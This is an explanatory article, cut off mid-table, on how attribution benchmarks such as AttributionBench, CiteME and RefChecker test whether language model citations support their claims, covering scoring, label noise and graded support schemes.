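# Attribution benchmarks for language model outputs: what support classification, citation matching and fact verification measure

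## Three questions a benchmark can ask about a citation

An attribution benchmark is a set of test cases, with known answers, about the link between a statement and its source. Researchers build these benchmarks because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes false. Many of these systems now attach citations so that readers can check the text. A citation helps only if the cited document supports the sentence, and checking this by hand is slow. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of about fifteen examples per hour of paid human work.

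*AttributionBench* (Li et al., 2024) tests whether a system can tell if a given passage supports a given statement. *CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert et al., 2024) tests whether a system can name the paper that a scientist cited at a particular point in a text. *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru et al., 2024) splits an answer into single facts and compares each one with a reference text.

These questions are easy to confuse, partly because of the field's vocabulary. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and counted 300 different metrics. Three quarters of the papers refer to citing, 62% to attributing and 13% to quoting, with some overlap. The survey makes a useful distinction between metrics that measure whether a source supports the text and metrics that measure whether the cited source matches a predefined list of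 correct sources.

A claim is a checkable statement in a model's output, either a full sentence or part of one. The source is the cited document, such as a twelve-page journal article. The evidence is the text that the judge of the claim actually sees, often one paragraph of the source. A claim is attributable when the evidence fully supports it. A judge who sees only one paragraph should therefore reject a claim that the paragraph doesn't support, even if the article as a whole does.

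### Support and truth

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) gives the usual definition of "supports", in a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s is attributable to evidence P if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s" with whatever level of confidence the evaluators have chosen.

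The test works only on a statement that a reader can understand with no context except the date. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how old the Beatles guitarist George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it replies "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that reply by itself, so the framework applies the test to a fuller paraphrase that names Harrison and the album, *Wonderwall Music*. The evidence is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out from the dates, so Rashkin and colleagues count the claim as attributable.

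Their human annotators first read the output without the source and judged whether they could understand it. If they could, they then saw the source and answered yes or no to whether it supported all of the information in the output, so one unsupported detail was enough for a no. In one example from the instructions, a reply says the New York subway opened in "late 1904", but the document gives only the year. The correct rating is no, the same as for a wholly invented reply.

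Annotators were also told to disregard whether the source was correct or trustworthy, which was left to a separate task. A claim copied faithfully from a mistaken press release is therefore attributable, even though it is false. True claims can also lack support. In one of the study's datasets, a human-written answer correctly states that the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. Annotators marked the answer as not attributable because the accompanying passage, about Liverpool football fans, names the musical but not the year.

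Such cases can be common. Among summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles that annotators could understand, only 54% of the human-written ones were fully attributable to the article, compared with 87% to 99% of those from three summarisation systems. Rashkin and colleagues suspect that the journalists drew on headlines, pictures and what sports readers already knew, so the other 46% of their summaries were not necessarily wrong.

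A correct answer can also have incomplete citations. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model gives that date but cites only the second document, the answer is right, but a reader cannot confirm all of it from the citation. Buchmann and Gurevych call this citation failure and distinguish it from response failure, in which no combination of the documents supports the answer. Schreieder and colleagues also treat correctness as a separate dimension and recommend measuring it in every evaluation, alongside support or citation matching.

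### Entailment and verifiers

The "according to" test needs a human reader. To automate it, researchers have borrowed an older language-processing task called recognising textual entailment, or natural language inference. The task is to decide whether text A entails statement B. In the standard definition, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* takes from 2006 work, A entails B if a human reading A would typically infer that B is most likely true.

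"Most likely" makes this relation looser than entailment in linguistics, where B must hold in every situation in which A holds. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes early annotation guidelines that accept very probable inferences as well as certain ones. The relation is also directional. A reader told that a team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries can infer that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults, but can't infer the exact figure from the rounded one.

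Another of Poliak's examples pairs the text "Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany" with the statement that Becker is a Wimbledon champion. The statement is true, since Becker won Wimbledon three times, but the correct label is "not entailed" because the text does not establish it.

Many entailment datasets divide "not entailed" into two labels, "contradiction" and "neutral". For example, if a text describes a woman talking on the phone while standing next to a dog, the statement "she is on the phone" is labeled "entailment", and "she is asleep" is labeled "contradiction". "She is walking her dog" is labeled "neutral" because the text neither establishes it nor rules it out.

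In attribution, the evidence is text A and the claim is statement B. The fit is good, but it doesn't settle how much background knowledge a reader may use. Rashkin and colleagues discuss a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, with evidence that lists the running times of three films. The times add up to 558 minutes, but a reader must already know that these three films make up the trilogy. Annotators can reasonably disagree about such a case. In the AIS study, two annotators who had training and detailed instructions gave the same item the same attribution rating about 90% of the time.

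A verifier is a model that judges whether evidence supports a claim. Researchers test a verifier by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, the answers the benchmark counts as correct. Gold labels usually come from people, so they reflect some of the disagreement between people about what counts as support.

### Scoring a verifier

A verifier can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an unsupported claim that it accepts, and a false negative is a supported claim that it rejects. Suppose a test contains 100 claims, of which 80 are attributable according to the gold labels, and a verifier produces these made-up results:

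| Gold label | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attributable (80 claims) | 76 | 4 (false negatives) |
| Not attributable (20 claims) | 14 (false positives) | 6 |

The verifier is right on 82 of 100 claims, only two more than a program that accepted every claim would get right. A high macro-F1, the score Li and colleagues report for AttributionBench, is harder to get by accepting every claim.

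F1 is calculated from precision and recall, separately for each label. For "attributable", precision is the share of accepted claims that were attributable, 76 out of 90, or 0.84. Recall is the share of attributable claims that the verifier accepted, 76 out of 80, or 0.95. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.89. For "not attributable", six of the ten claims the verifier rejected were unsupported, so precision is 0.60. The verifier rejected only six of the twenty unsupported claims, so recall is 0.30, and F1 is 0.40.

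Macro-F1 is the plain average of 0.89 and 0.40, about 0.65. Each label counts for half of the score, no matter how few claims have that label. The program that accepts everything gets 0.89 for the first label and zero for the second, so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that two different formulas are called macro F1. The second formula averages precision and recall over the labels first, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. On the table above, it gives 0.67 instead of 0.65. That difference is small, but in extreme cases the gap can reach 0.5, and the choice of formula can change which of two systems ranks higher.

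### One invented sentence, three tests

The drug, trial and article in this example are invented. A chatbot writes: "In a trial of 412 adults, people who took pelorin had half as many migraine days as people who took a placebo [1]." The citation leads to a journal article, *Pelorin for the Prevention of Migraine*. The relevant extract reads: "We randomly assigned 412 adults to pelorin or placebo. In the third month, the pelorin group had a mean of 4.0 migraine days and the placebo group 8.0."

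| Type of test | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Support classification, as in AttributionBench | The claim and the extract | "Attributable" |
| Citation recovery, as in CiteME | The sentence with its citation hidden, and no extract | The title *Pelorin for the Prevention of Migraine* |
| Fact-by-fact checking, as in RefChecker | The chatbot's answer and the extract as reference text | A list of facts, each with the label "entailment" |

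In the first test, the system receives both texts and only has to compare them. If a citation marker points to several passages, AttributionBench joins them into one piece of evidence.

The citation-recovery system has to identify the article, from memory or by searching, and the scorer compares its answer with the recorded title. The actual CiteME excerpts come from published machine learning papers by human authors, not from a chatbot as in the example here.

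Before the comparison, RefChecker uses one model to rewrite the answer as claim-triplets, which are facts in the form of subject, relation and object. The pelorin sentence might yield (trial, number of participants, 412 adults) and (pelorin group, migraine days compared with placebo group, half as many). A second model then labels each triplet. If the chatbot had written "214 adults", the first triplet would be a contradiction. If it had added that the trial took place in Norway, a third triplet would be neutral, because the extract gives no location. In AttributionBench's scheme, either mistake would make the whole claim "not attributable", without showing which part failed.

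The tests can also give different results for the same citation. Suppose a system is given the sentence with its citation hidden and returns a later review article on migraine drugs. The review describes the trial of 412 adults and repeats its finding of half as many migraine days on pelorin. A verifier that reads this passage should accept the claim, but the citation-recovery test marks the answer wrong because the author cited the trial report. Whether that penalty is fair depends on what the citation is for. A reader needs the original report to credit the researchers or inspect their data, but the review could be enough to confirm the result.

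If the sentence instead said that people on pelorin had half as many migraine days "after a year", and still cited the trial report, a system that names the report would get full marks for citation recovery, since that is what the author cited. But the report's results stop at the third month. A verifier with the full text should answer "not attributable", and a fact-by-fact checker should label the one-year result neutral while still accepting the figure of 412 adults. The mistake is the author's, and a gold label that records which paper an author cited doesn't show whether the author read it correctly.

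### Backing a statement and causing it

In machine learning, "attribution" can also refer to where a model's output came from. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attributions, which are sources that support a statement, from contributive attributions, which are sources that caused the model to produce it.

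Formally, a corroborative evaluator takes a piece of output and a source, and returns 1 if the source corroborates the output and 0 if not. "Corroborates" can mean an exact match, a valid paraphrase or, most often in practice, textual entailment. The result doesn't depend on which model wrote the output.

A contributive evaluator compares the model with a hypothetical second model trained on the same data minus one document. One version measures how much the removal changes the model's loss, a number for how poorly the model predicts the output. Another measures the change in the output's meaning. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, the original model gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If the second model's output is "At least 3,000 kilometers", the missing document contributed to the original answer. If it is "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute in this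 sense, since only the wording has changed. Buchmann and Gurevych apply the same idea to text in a model's prompt, where researchers can remove a passage and measure how the probability of the output changes without retraining the model.

The source that corroborates a sentence can differ from the source that caused the chatbot to write it. The chatbot might have picked up the pelorin result from a news story in its training data, written the sentence from that, and then searched for a respectable source to cite and found the journal article, which corroborates the sentence.

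AttributionBench, CiteME and RefChecker all concern corroboration. In CiteME, a human author chose the supporting source, and the system has to find it. None of the three tests whether a model still writes the same sentence after researchers take a document away from it.

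## Judging whether a passage supports a claim: AttributionBench

AttributionBench is a collection of claims from AI-written answers, each paired with its evidence. Researchers had already built several such collections, but their labels and test data differed, so nobody could tell whether one team's verifier was better than another's. Li and colleagues converted examples from seven of these datasets to a single format.

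### Two texts in, one label out

The starting point is a question Q and a model's response R, which contains claims c₁ to cₙ. Each claim cᵢ has a set of evidence passages Eᵢ. The verifier is a function f that takes the claim and its passages, joined end to end, and returns one of two labels:

f(cᵢ, concat(Eᵢ)) → {attributable, not attributable}

The question and the full response are optional inputs, and the main tests leave them out. Joining the passages lets a verifier accept a claim that needs two documents, such as one with the fact that Kinshasa is a capital and another with the date of a coup there. A claim also still counts as supported when the second citation is useless, as long as the first one is enough.

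Some of the source datasets had more than two labels. Annotators for Stanford-GenSearch chose between full, partial and no support. AttrEval-GenSearch used "attributable", "contradictory" and "extrapolatory", the last for claims that go beyond the evidence. According to the paper's appendix, labels such as "fully attributable" and "completely supported" became "attributable", and everything else, including partial support, became "not attributable". This conversion discards information that graded labels are meant to keep.

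### The seven datasets

Four datasets supply both training and test examples. Their test sets are called "in-distribution" because AttributionBench's training set contains similar material. The other three datasets, called "out-of-distribution", supply only test examples, and their questions do not overlap with those of the first four.

| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Training examples | Test examples |
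|---|---|---:|---:|
| ExpertQA | GPT-4 and Bing Chat, answering specialists' questions | 4,442 | 612 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | Four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity | 4,784 | 600 |
| AttributedQA | Google's PaLM, with ChatGPT expanding its answers into sentences | 2,000 | 230 |
| LFQA | Long answers from WebGPT, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca | 2,096 | 168 |
| BEGIN | Dialogue systems, including ones built on GPT-2 | – | 436 |
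| HAGRID | GPT-3.5, with evidence from Wikipedia | – | 1,088 |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | Bing's chatbot, first cited sentence of each answer | – | 162 |

That makes 13,322 training examples, 1,610 in-distribution test examples and 1,686 out-of-distribution ones. (An appendix table prints much smaller numbers for Stanford-GenSearch, but those don't add up to the totals.)

The judges, like the claims, vary between datasets. For ExpertQA, 484 participants from 32 fields wrote questions and then assessed the answers to their own. For AttributedQA, annotators followed the AIS rules.

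Li and colleagues balanced the labels, so half of the examples in each set are attributable. A program that accepts every claim is right half the time but gets a macro-F1 of only 33 out of 100. Real citations rarely split so evenly, so a verifier's score on these sets doesn't directly show how well it would perform in use.

### Scores in 2024

Li and colleagues tested eleven models, most of them both zero-shot and fine-tuned. In the zero-shot condition, the model received an instruction but no training on the task. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 zero-shot with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes an explanation before its label. In the fine-tuned condition, they first trained the model further on the 13,322 examples. The table gives selected macro-F1 scores.

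| Verifier | Condition | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | ExpertQA alone |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 67.2 | 78.0 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot, with reasoning | 73.3 | 78.9 | 59.2 |
| FLAN-UL2 (20 billion parameters) | Zero-shot | 73.6 | 81.3 | 59.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuned | 77.7 | 81.9 | 61.1 |
| FLAN-T5 (11 billion) | Fine-tuned | 78.5 | 81.1 | 61.8 |
| AttrScore-FLAN-T5 (3 billion) | Fine-tuned | 77.7 | 84.2 | 56.8 |

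The often-quoted "around 80%" macro-F1 for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 is a rounded summary of two averages, 77.7 in-distribution and 81.9 out-of-distribution. Both averages give each dataset equal weight, so the 168 examples in LFQA count as much as the 612 in ExpertQA. If every example is weighted equally instead, the printed error rates imply accuracy of about 75% in-distribution and 81% out-of-distribution.

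Much stronger models have since replaced all of these verifiers, but the figure is still cited. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a paper on deep research systems, repeats it in its review of earlier benchmarks.

Bigger models were not reliably better. GPT-4 with reasoning scored slightly below FLAN-UL2, an open model. Training on entailment data mattered more than size. T5-XXL-TRUE, which had this training, scored 80.5 zero-shot on the out-of-distribution sets, compared with 71.6 for the equally large FLAN-T5. The main difference was that FLAN-T5 accepted unsupported claims more often. On HAGRID, where half of the examples are unsupported, its false positives made up 30.6% of all examples, which means it accepted about 61% of the unsupported claims. T5-XXL-TRUE's false positives made up 14.4% of all examples.

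Surprisingly, most verifiers did better on data they had not trained on. ExpertQA explains this for GPT-3.5, whose fine-tuned in-distribution average would be 83.3 without it. No verifier scored above 61.8 on ExpertQA, even though that dataset supplied a third of the training examples. Fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's score from 62.0 to 82.0 on Stanford-GenSearch but only from 55.3 to 61.1 on ExpertQA. On ExpertQA, false positives fell from 30.4% to 18.8% of all examples, but a rise in false negatives from 12.1% to 19.9% offset most of that improvement.

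Li and colleagues suggest that long evidence makes some datasets harder, including Stanford-GenSearch and HAGRID. Their own statistics don't fit this well, since HAGRID's evidence has an average length of 149, close to the 140 of AttributedQA, where zero-shot models did better. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) later found that Stanford-GenSearch had the shortest evidence of the four in-distribution test sets, at 82 words on average, and LFQA the longest, at 321.

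Two rows of the preprint's out-of-distribution table look like a copying mistake. The smaller FLAN-T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, have identical figures before and after fine-tuning in all ten columns. Fine-tuning raised their in-distribution averages by 16.5 and 5.3 points, so no change at all on the out-of-distribution sets would be strange. The paper also reports an average out-of-distribution gain of 4.6 points from fine-tuning, but the rows as printed give 4.0 at most. It is safer to draw no conclusion about how well these two models generalised.

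### Extra context and stricter instructions

Annotators may have seen the user's question and the rest of the response, so Li and colleagues tried adding one or both to GPT-3.5's input. None of the additions raised its average score over the seven test sets, and some lowered it.

The errors suggest that when the prompt included the question, GPT-3.5 tended to confuse whether the extract supported the claim with whether it helped answer the question. Suppose a user asks whether pelorin, the invented migraine drug from the earlier example, is safe in pregnancy, and one sentence of the reply states that 412 adults took part in the trial. The extract fully supports that sentence but doesn't answer the question. In cases like this, GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "not attributable", despite an instruction to base its judgment on the claim alone. Adding the whole response caused similar confusion over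 which details belonged to the claim.

Changing the instructions did little more. The basic prompt simply asks the model to verify whether the reference supports the claim, and with it GPT-3.5 accepted too many claims. Li and colleagues wrote three longer prompts, each building on the one before:

- The first told the model to break the claim and the evidence into their components.
- The second added that every component needs direct and explicit support, and warned against reading too much into the evidence.
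- The third allowed summarising and a little inference, and told the model not to be too strict about vague wording.

Accuracy and F1 rose slightly at best. What changed was the ratio of false positives to false negatives.

Instructing the model to be strict makes it accept fewer claims, but doesn't make it better at telling good inferences from bad ones. It rejects more of the loose paraphrases, but also rejects claims like the one about George Harrison's age, which a reader has to work out from two dates. A less strict instruction makes it accept more of both.

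Reasoning before answering did reduce errors substantially on some datasets. For GPT-4 on Stanford-GenSearch, it cut total errors from 36.7% to 28.0% of examples. On ExpertQA, the total barely changed, from 40.8% to 40.2%, because false positives fell by 6.5 points but false negatives rose by 5.9 points.

### What went wrong in 321 cases

To find the causes, Li and colleagues read 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made with chain-of-thought prompting, where the model's written explanations give some clue to what went wrong. They took 25 false positives and 25 false negatives from each of the four largest test sets and every error from the three smaller ones, so the sample is not proportional. It includes 50 of the about 270 errors on HAGRID and all 29 on AttrEval-GenSearch.

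In 66% of the sample, the model missed fine detail, such as a number, a name, a date or a logical connection. Among the false positives of this kind, it overlooked part of the claim in 43% of cases and made an unjustified inference in 41%. Among the false negatives, it ignored or misread part of the evidence in about 46% of cases and failed to make a necessary inference or summary in 39%. The model therefore inferred too much in some cases and too little in others, which is consistent with the failure of the stricter prompts.

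Another 26.8% arose because the annotators and the model had different information. These were cases where the evidence was ambiguous or incomplete (15.6% of the sample) or the label looked wrong for the evidence given (11.2%). The remaining 7% or so included trouble with numbers and symbols, misunderstandings of the task and gaps in common sense.

The paper illustrates the three main categories with one example each. They are worth going through, because two of them can be read differently.

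The example of missed detail is the claim "He was once an important member of the Party but became a traitor." The evidence describes a man who "seems to have been a Party leader" and who fell out of favor with the regime. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim on the grounds that falling out of favor matches becoming a traitor. The gold label, "not attributable", is right because a politician can lose favor by backing the wrong faction without betraying anyone. The claim also states his Party role as fact, without the evidence's "seems".

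In the example of ambiguous evidence, the claim is "Kellie Pickler won season 16 of Dancing with the Stars." The evidence, which includes the title of an article on the American show's sixteenth season, states that "Pickler and her partner Derek Hough won the competition". GPT-3.5 accepted the claim, but the annotators had marked it "not attributable". Li and colleagues explain that the surname alone is ambiguous.

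That standard is very demanding. Under the AIS definition, the article supports the claim if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to this article, Kellie Pickler won season 16". Most readers surely would, unless they had reason to think two people called Pickler were competing. GPT-3.5 arguably gave the better answer, but the benchmark counts it as a false positive.

The example of a label issue is the claim "Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002", which ends in the stray words "as highlighted in and", apparently left behind when someone deleted the citation markers. The evidence is a sentence from a football article that gives 2026 as Ireland's next possible appearance and dates the team's last involvement in the finals to "24 years earlier". The annotators chose "attributable". GPT-3.5 classified the claim as not attributable, and its explanation dated the start of Ireland's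 absence to 1994, a year that isn't in the quoted evidence.

Li and colleagues agree with the model, writing that nobody could reach "attributable" from this extract, although the full web page might support the claim. But a reader who understands "the finals" as the World Cup finals can subtract 24 from 2026 to get 2002, just as with Harrison's age. The label looks correct, and the model's error looks like a missed inference, which belongs in the first category.

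Two disputed examples out of three are weak evidence about the other 318 cases. But if the showcase examples can be argued either way, the boundary between the 66% and the 26.8% can't be very firm.

### Annotators saw more than the verifiers

The mismatch behind the 26.8% comes from how evidence was taken from its source. In several of the datasets, annotators looked at a whole web page (the source) and copied out the part that seemed useful (the evidence). AttributionBench gives a verifier only the evidence, so the verifier may be scored against a label that describes the whole page.

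In the pelorin example, a chatbot might also say that the trial took place in Norway. The annotator has read the journal article, which lists the Norwegian hospitals in its methods section, and marks the claim "attributable". But the annotator copies out only the paragraph with the results. A verifier that sees only that paragraph should answer "not attributable", yet it loses a point for doing so.

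Annotators also tend to read an answer's claims in order, so when the fourth sentence says "he", they can tell from the earlier ones who is meant. A verifier that receives only the fourth sentence lacks that context. Sometimes the support for a claim is spread over an entire page, so no short extract could contain it.

The 26.8% is a share of one model's errors, and in many of those cases the label is reasonable for somebody who has seen the page. As Li and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong. But these problems are a reason to question the high agreement rates that the source datasets report, because two annotators who have both read the same page can agree perfectly on a label that the extract doesn't justify.

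Adding extra inputs didn't raise the score, even though the full response could have cleared up some of the pronouns. The response could not have supplied the missing parts of the web page. Testing a verifier with whole pages would be the obvious next step, but the paper's input tests added only the question and the response.

### Scores since 2024

There appears to be no published macro-F1 on the full test sets for a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. The project page by Li and colleagues has no leaderboard or later results. Only partial results are available, and one set of figures is unreliable.

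In *Document Attribution*, Rawte, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o by asking it whether the reference entails the claim. Most of their in-distribution figures for GPT-4o, including the average of 64.1, are identical to those for a fine-tuned RoBERTa model in the 2024 paper, so they can't be GPT-4o's results.

The out-of-distribution average of 81.5 reported by Rawte and colleagues is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 78.9, because it is the F1 for the "attributable" label alone, while GPT-4's score is a macro-F1, which averages the F1 of both labels. On BEGIN, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 42.7% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 5.5% of the supported ones, which gives an F1 of 80 for "attributable" and 70 for "not attributable", and a macro-F1 of 75. Over the three datasets, macro-F1 comes to about 78, no better than GPT-4 with reasoning.

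Ding and colleagues instead used AUROC, the probability that a verifier scores a randomly chosen attributable claim higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike F1, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for accepting a claim. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to rate support from 0 to 1 on 120 examples from each in-distribution set. They also ran eight cheaper automatic scorers on the full sets, including one that only measures how many words the claim and the evidence share.

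| Dataset | Claude Opus 4.8 | Word overlap | Best of the eight cheap scorers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AttributedQA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| LFQA | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| ExpertQA | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. The model gave no usable score for 72 of its 480 examples, and the researchers cut off the evidence at 1,500 characters, which is probably too short for many LFQA passages. Counting each missing score as 0.5 lowers the results only a little, to between 0.71 and 0.89.

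On Stanford-GenSearch, counting shared words separated supported from unsupported claims about as well as a frontier model did. This could happen if the search engines' supported sentences mostly copy the wording of the page and the unsupported ones don't. A word-overlap scorer could do well on this dataset but miss the errors that matter most to a reader. If a chatbot wrote "214 adults" instead of "412 adults", for example, the score would barely change, since almost every word would still match.

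The ranking of the low-compute scorers also changed from one dataset to the next. A standard entailment model came first on AttributedQA, with 0.90, but scored 0.53 on LFQA, barely above guessing. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, scored 0.69 on AttributedQA and 0.91 on LFQA. When Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, it scored 0.17 lower on average than that dataset's best scorer. A single AttributionBench average doesn't show these differences, so anyone choosing a verifier needs to test it on claims like their own.

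### How high could a perfect verifier score?

Suppose a share e of the gold labels is wrong. A perfect verifier then scores 1 − e, since the benchmark marks it down wherever the label is wrong. A verifier with true accuracy a gets a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

if its errors are unrelated to those in the labels. The second term covers the cases where verifier and label are wrong together. With a true accuracy of 90% and 10% wrong labels, the measured accuracy is 82%. Differences between verifiers shrink as well, by a factor of 1 − 2e, so a real improvement of ten points shows up as eight.

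The 2024 error analysis allows a rough estimate of e. GPT-3.5 with reasoning got about 28% of all test examples wrong. If 11.2% of those errors are label issues, about 3% of all labels are suspect. Including the ambiguous cases raises this to 7.5%. The ceiling on accuracy would be between about 92% and 97%. This range is probably too high, because a study of a model's errors misses the wrong labels that the model matched. The sample was also not proportional.

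The agreement of about 90% between annotators in the AIS study suggests a similar range for the ceiling. If each annotator is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². At 90% agreement, p is about 5%, so a perfect verifier would match one annotator's labels about 95% of the time. But annotators who both see a web page that the verifier can't see may both give a label that the extract alone doesn't support. Their errors are then not independent, and the true ceiling could again be lower.

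A small experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests that it may be much lower. They had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 examples, 40 from each in-distribution dataset, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The two models had a kappa of 0.83 with each other but about 0.47 with the human labels. If both labels are about equally common, these values correspond to agreement on roughly 92% and 74% of examples.

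Two judges who each match the labels 74% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree with each other on only about 62% of examples. These two models agree on 92%, so they mostly differ from the human labels on the same examples, about 22% of the total. Either the models make the same mistakes, or the labels on those examples don't follow from the evidence. If every one of those labels were wrong, a perfect verifier would score about 78%, which is roughly what the fine-tuned verifiers of 2024 already scored. Ding and colleagues warn against concluding that the labels are wrong, since agreement between models doesn't show that the models are right.

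The results vary by dataset. On AttributedQA, which has short factual claims, the two models matched 93% and 88% of the human labels. On ExpertQA they matched 58% and 63%, though with only 40 examples, each of these figures could easily be off by several points. GPT-4 did about as well in 2024, so accuracy on this dataset seems to have barely improved despite two years of rapid progress in language models.

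Doubtful labels are a likely reason. Fine-tuning can teach a verifier any consistent habit of the annotators, such as leniency, but it can't supply what a specialist knew or read elsewhere on the page. With more than 4,400 training examples from ExpertQA, every verifier still scored near 60. The labels do carry some information, since no verifier could beat chance on pure noise, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the best lightweight scorer. If the scores for supported and unsupported claims follow two bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, 0.73 corresponds to about 67% accuracy at the best cut-off. So there was some room to improve on the 2024 scores, though perhaps not much.

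Settling such disputes requires people to re-examine the examples where verifiers and labels disagree. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AtomCite* for their benchmark of citations to pages of scanned documents, whose original labels came from an automatic rule. Two annotators reviewed the 914 citations that were labelled as errors but that at least one verifier had judged differently. They confirmed 355 of the labels, overturned 450 (nearly half) and could not agree on 109. Human labels such as those in AttributionBench should be more accurate, but nobody can know by how much without a similar review.

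Wrong labels can also change which verifier ranks highest. Under the automatic labels, a verifier that read only the text of a page seemed better than one that also used the page image, which Qian and colleagues attribute to label noise. *Cited but Not Verified* reports that Seo and colleagues (2025) compared verifiers on 14 benchmarks and found that ambiguous annotations also substantially affected the ranking.

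## What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Sorting claims into "attributable" and "not attributable" relies on three assumptions that don't fully hold. It assumes that support has no intermediate degrees, that the claim and the cited passage are enough to determine the label, and that competent annotators who read both will choose the same label. Using only two labels still has practical advantages.

### Degrees of support and kinds of failure

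The label "not attributable" covers failures that have little in common. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides it into "contradictory" and "extrapolatory" (beyond the evidence) in a scheme called AttrScore. AttrEval-GenSearch takes these two labels from that scheme.

In one example, an answer gives Germany's 2020 unemployment rate as 4.31%, but the page it cites gives 3.81%, which is a contradiction. In another, an answer states that California had the highest average petrol price in the United States in June 2022, at $6.34 a gallon. The quoted part of the cited article gives a national average of $4.865 and mentions ten states above $5, but has no figure for California. The claim is therefore extrapolatory, though it may well be true.

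Other schemes grade the amount of support. In the 2024 RAG Track of TREC, a long-running series of contests for search systems, the systems had to write answers that cite passages from a large collection. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes the judges' three grades: full support, partial support (for some parts of the sentence but not others) and no support. CAQA, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), combines degrees of support with kinds of error.

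The extract from the invented pelorin trial, which gives 412 participants but no location or price, shows how the schemes compare.

| Claim | AttributionBench | AttrScore | TREC 2024 | CAQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial had 412 participants. | Attributable | Attributable | Full support | Supportive |
| The trial had 412 participants, all in Norway. | Not attributable | Extrapolatory | Partial support | Partially supportive |
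| The trial had 214 participants. | Not attributable | Contradictory | No support | Contradictory |
| Pelorin costs less than older migraine drugs. | Not attributable | Extrapolatory | No support | Irrelevant |

The claim about Norway needs a small change, either deleting "all in Norway" or adding a citation to a text that lists the hospitals. The claim about 214 participants needs a different number. Searching for another source would be a mistake, because the search might turn up a page with the same error, which would then support the wrong figure. The extract contains nothing that could correct the claim about price. Another source might support that claim, but if nobody can find one, the claim should be removed.

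A program that receives only the label "not attributable" can't choose between these repairs. Yue and colleagues make a similar argument for separating error types, but their experiments test only whether models can detect the errors, not whether the labels lead to better corrections.

Partial support is common. Hu, Chen and colleagues reviewed 234 answers from a system built on Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023. The citations fully supported 44.4% of the answers and partly supported 24.8%. Another 12.0% of the answers cited irrelevant evidence, and 10.7% cited evidence that contradicted them. If a yes-or-no label counted partial support as a "no", about half of the citations marked "no" would support part of the answer. In the TREC study, human judges working from scratch gave 25% of 6,742 citations the middle grade, partial support.

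### Which failures verifiers confuse

CAQA contains about 161,000 examples, too many to label by hand, so Hu, Chen and colleagues labelled each example according to how they generated it. They started from questions whose answers follow from a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as subject, relation and object. To make a supportive citation, they used ChatGPT to write the facts that lead to the answer as prose. For a partially supportive citation, they deleted some of the facts before this step. For a contradictory one, they replaced the answer with something else of the same type, and for an irrelevant one, they swapped in facts about other things.

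One question asks for the official languages of the politician Mohammad Najibullah's country. The citation must show that Najibullah was president of Afghanistan and that Pashto and Dari are official languages there. If the first fact is missing, a reader can confirm the languages of Afghanistan but not that it is the right country. The claim about Norway, by contrast, contains one detail too many. Both count as partial support, but cutting words would not fix the Najibullah answer, which needs a second citation.

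The table shows F1 for each category, from 0 to 1, for some of the 25 verifiers in the study. "With examples" means the prompt included one solved example for each category.

| Verifier | Supportive | Partially supportive | Contradictory | Irrelevant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
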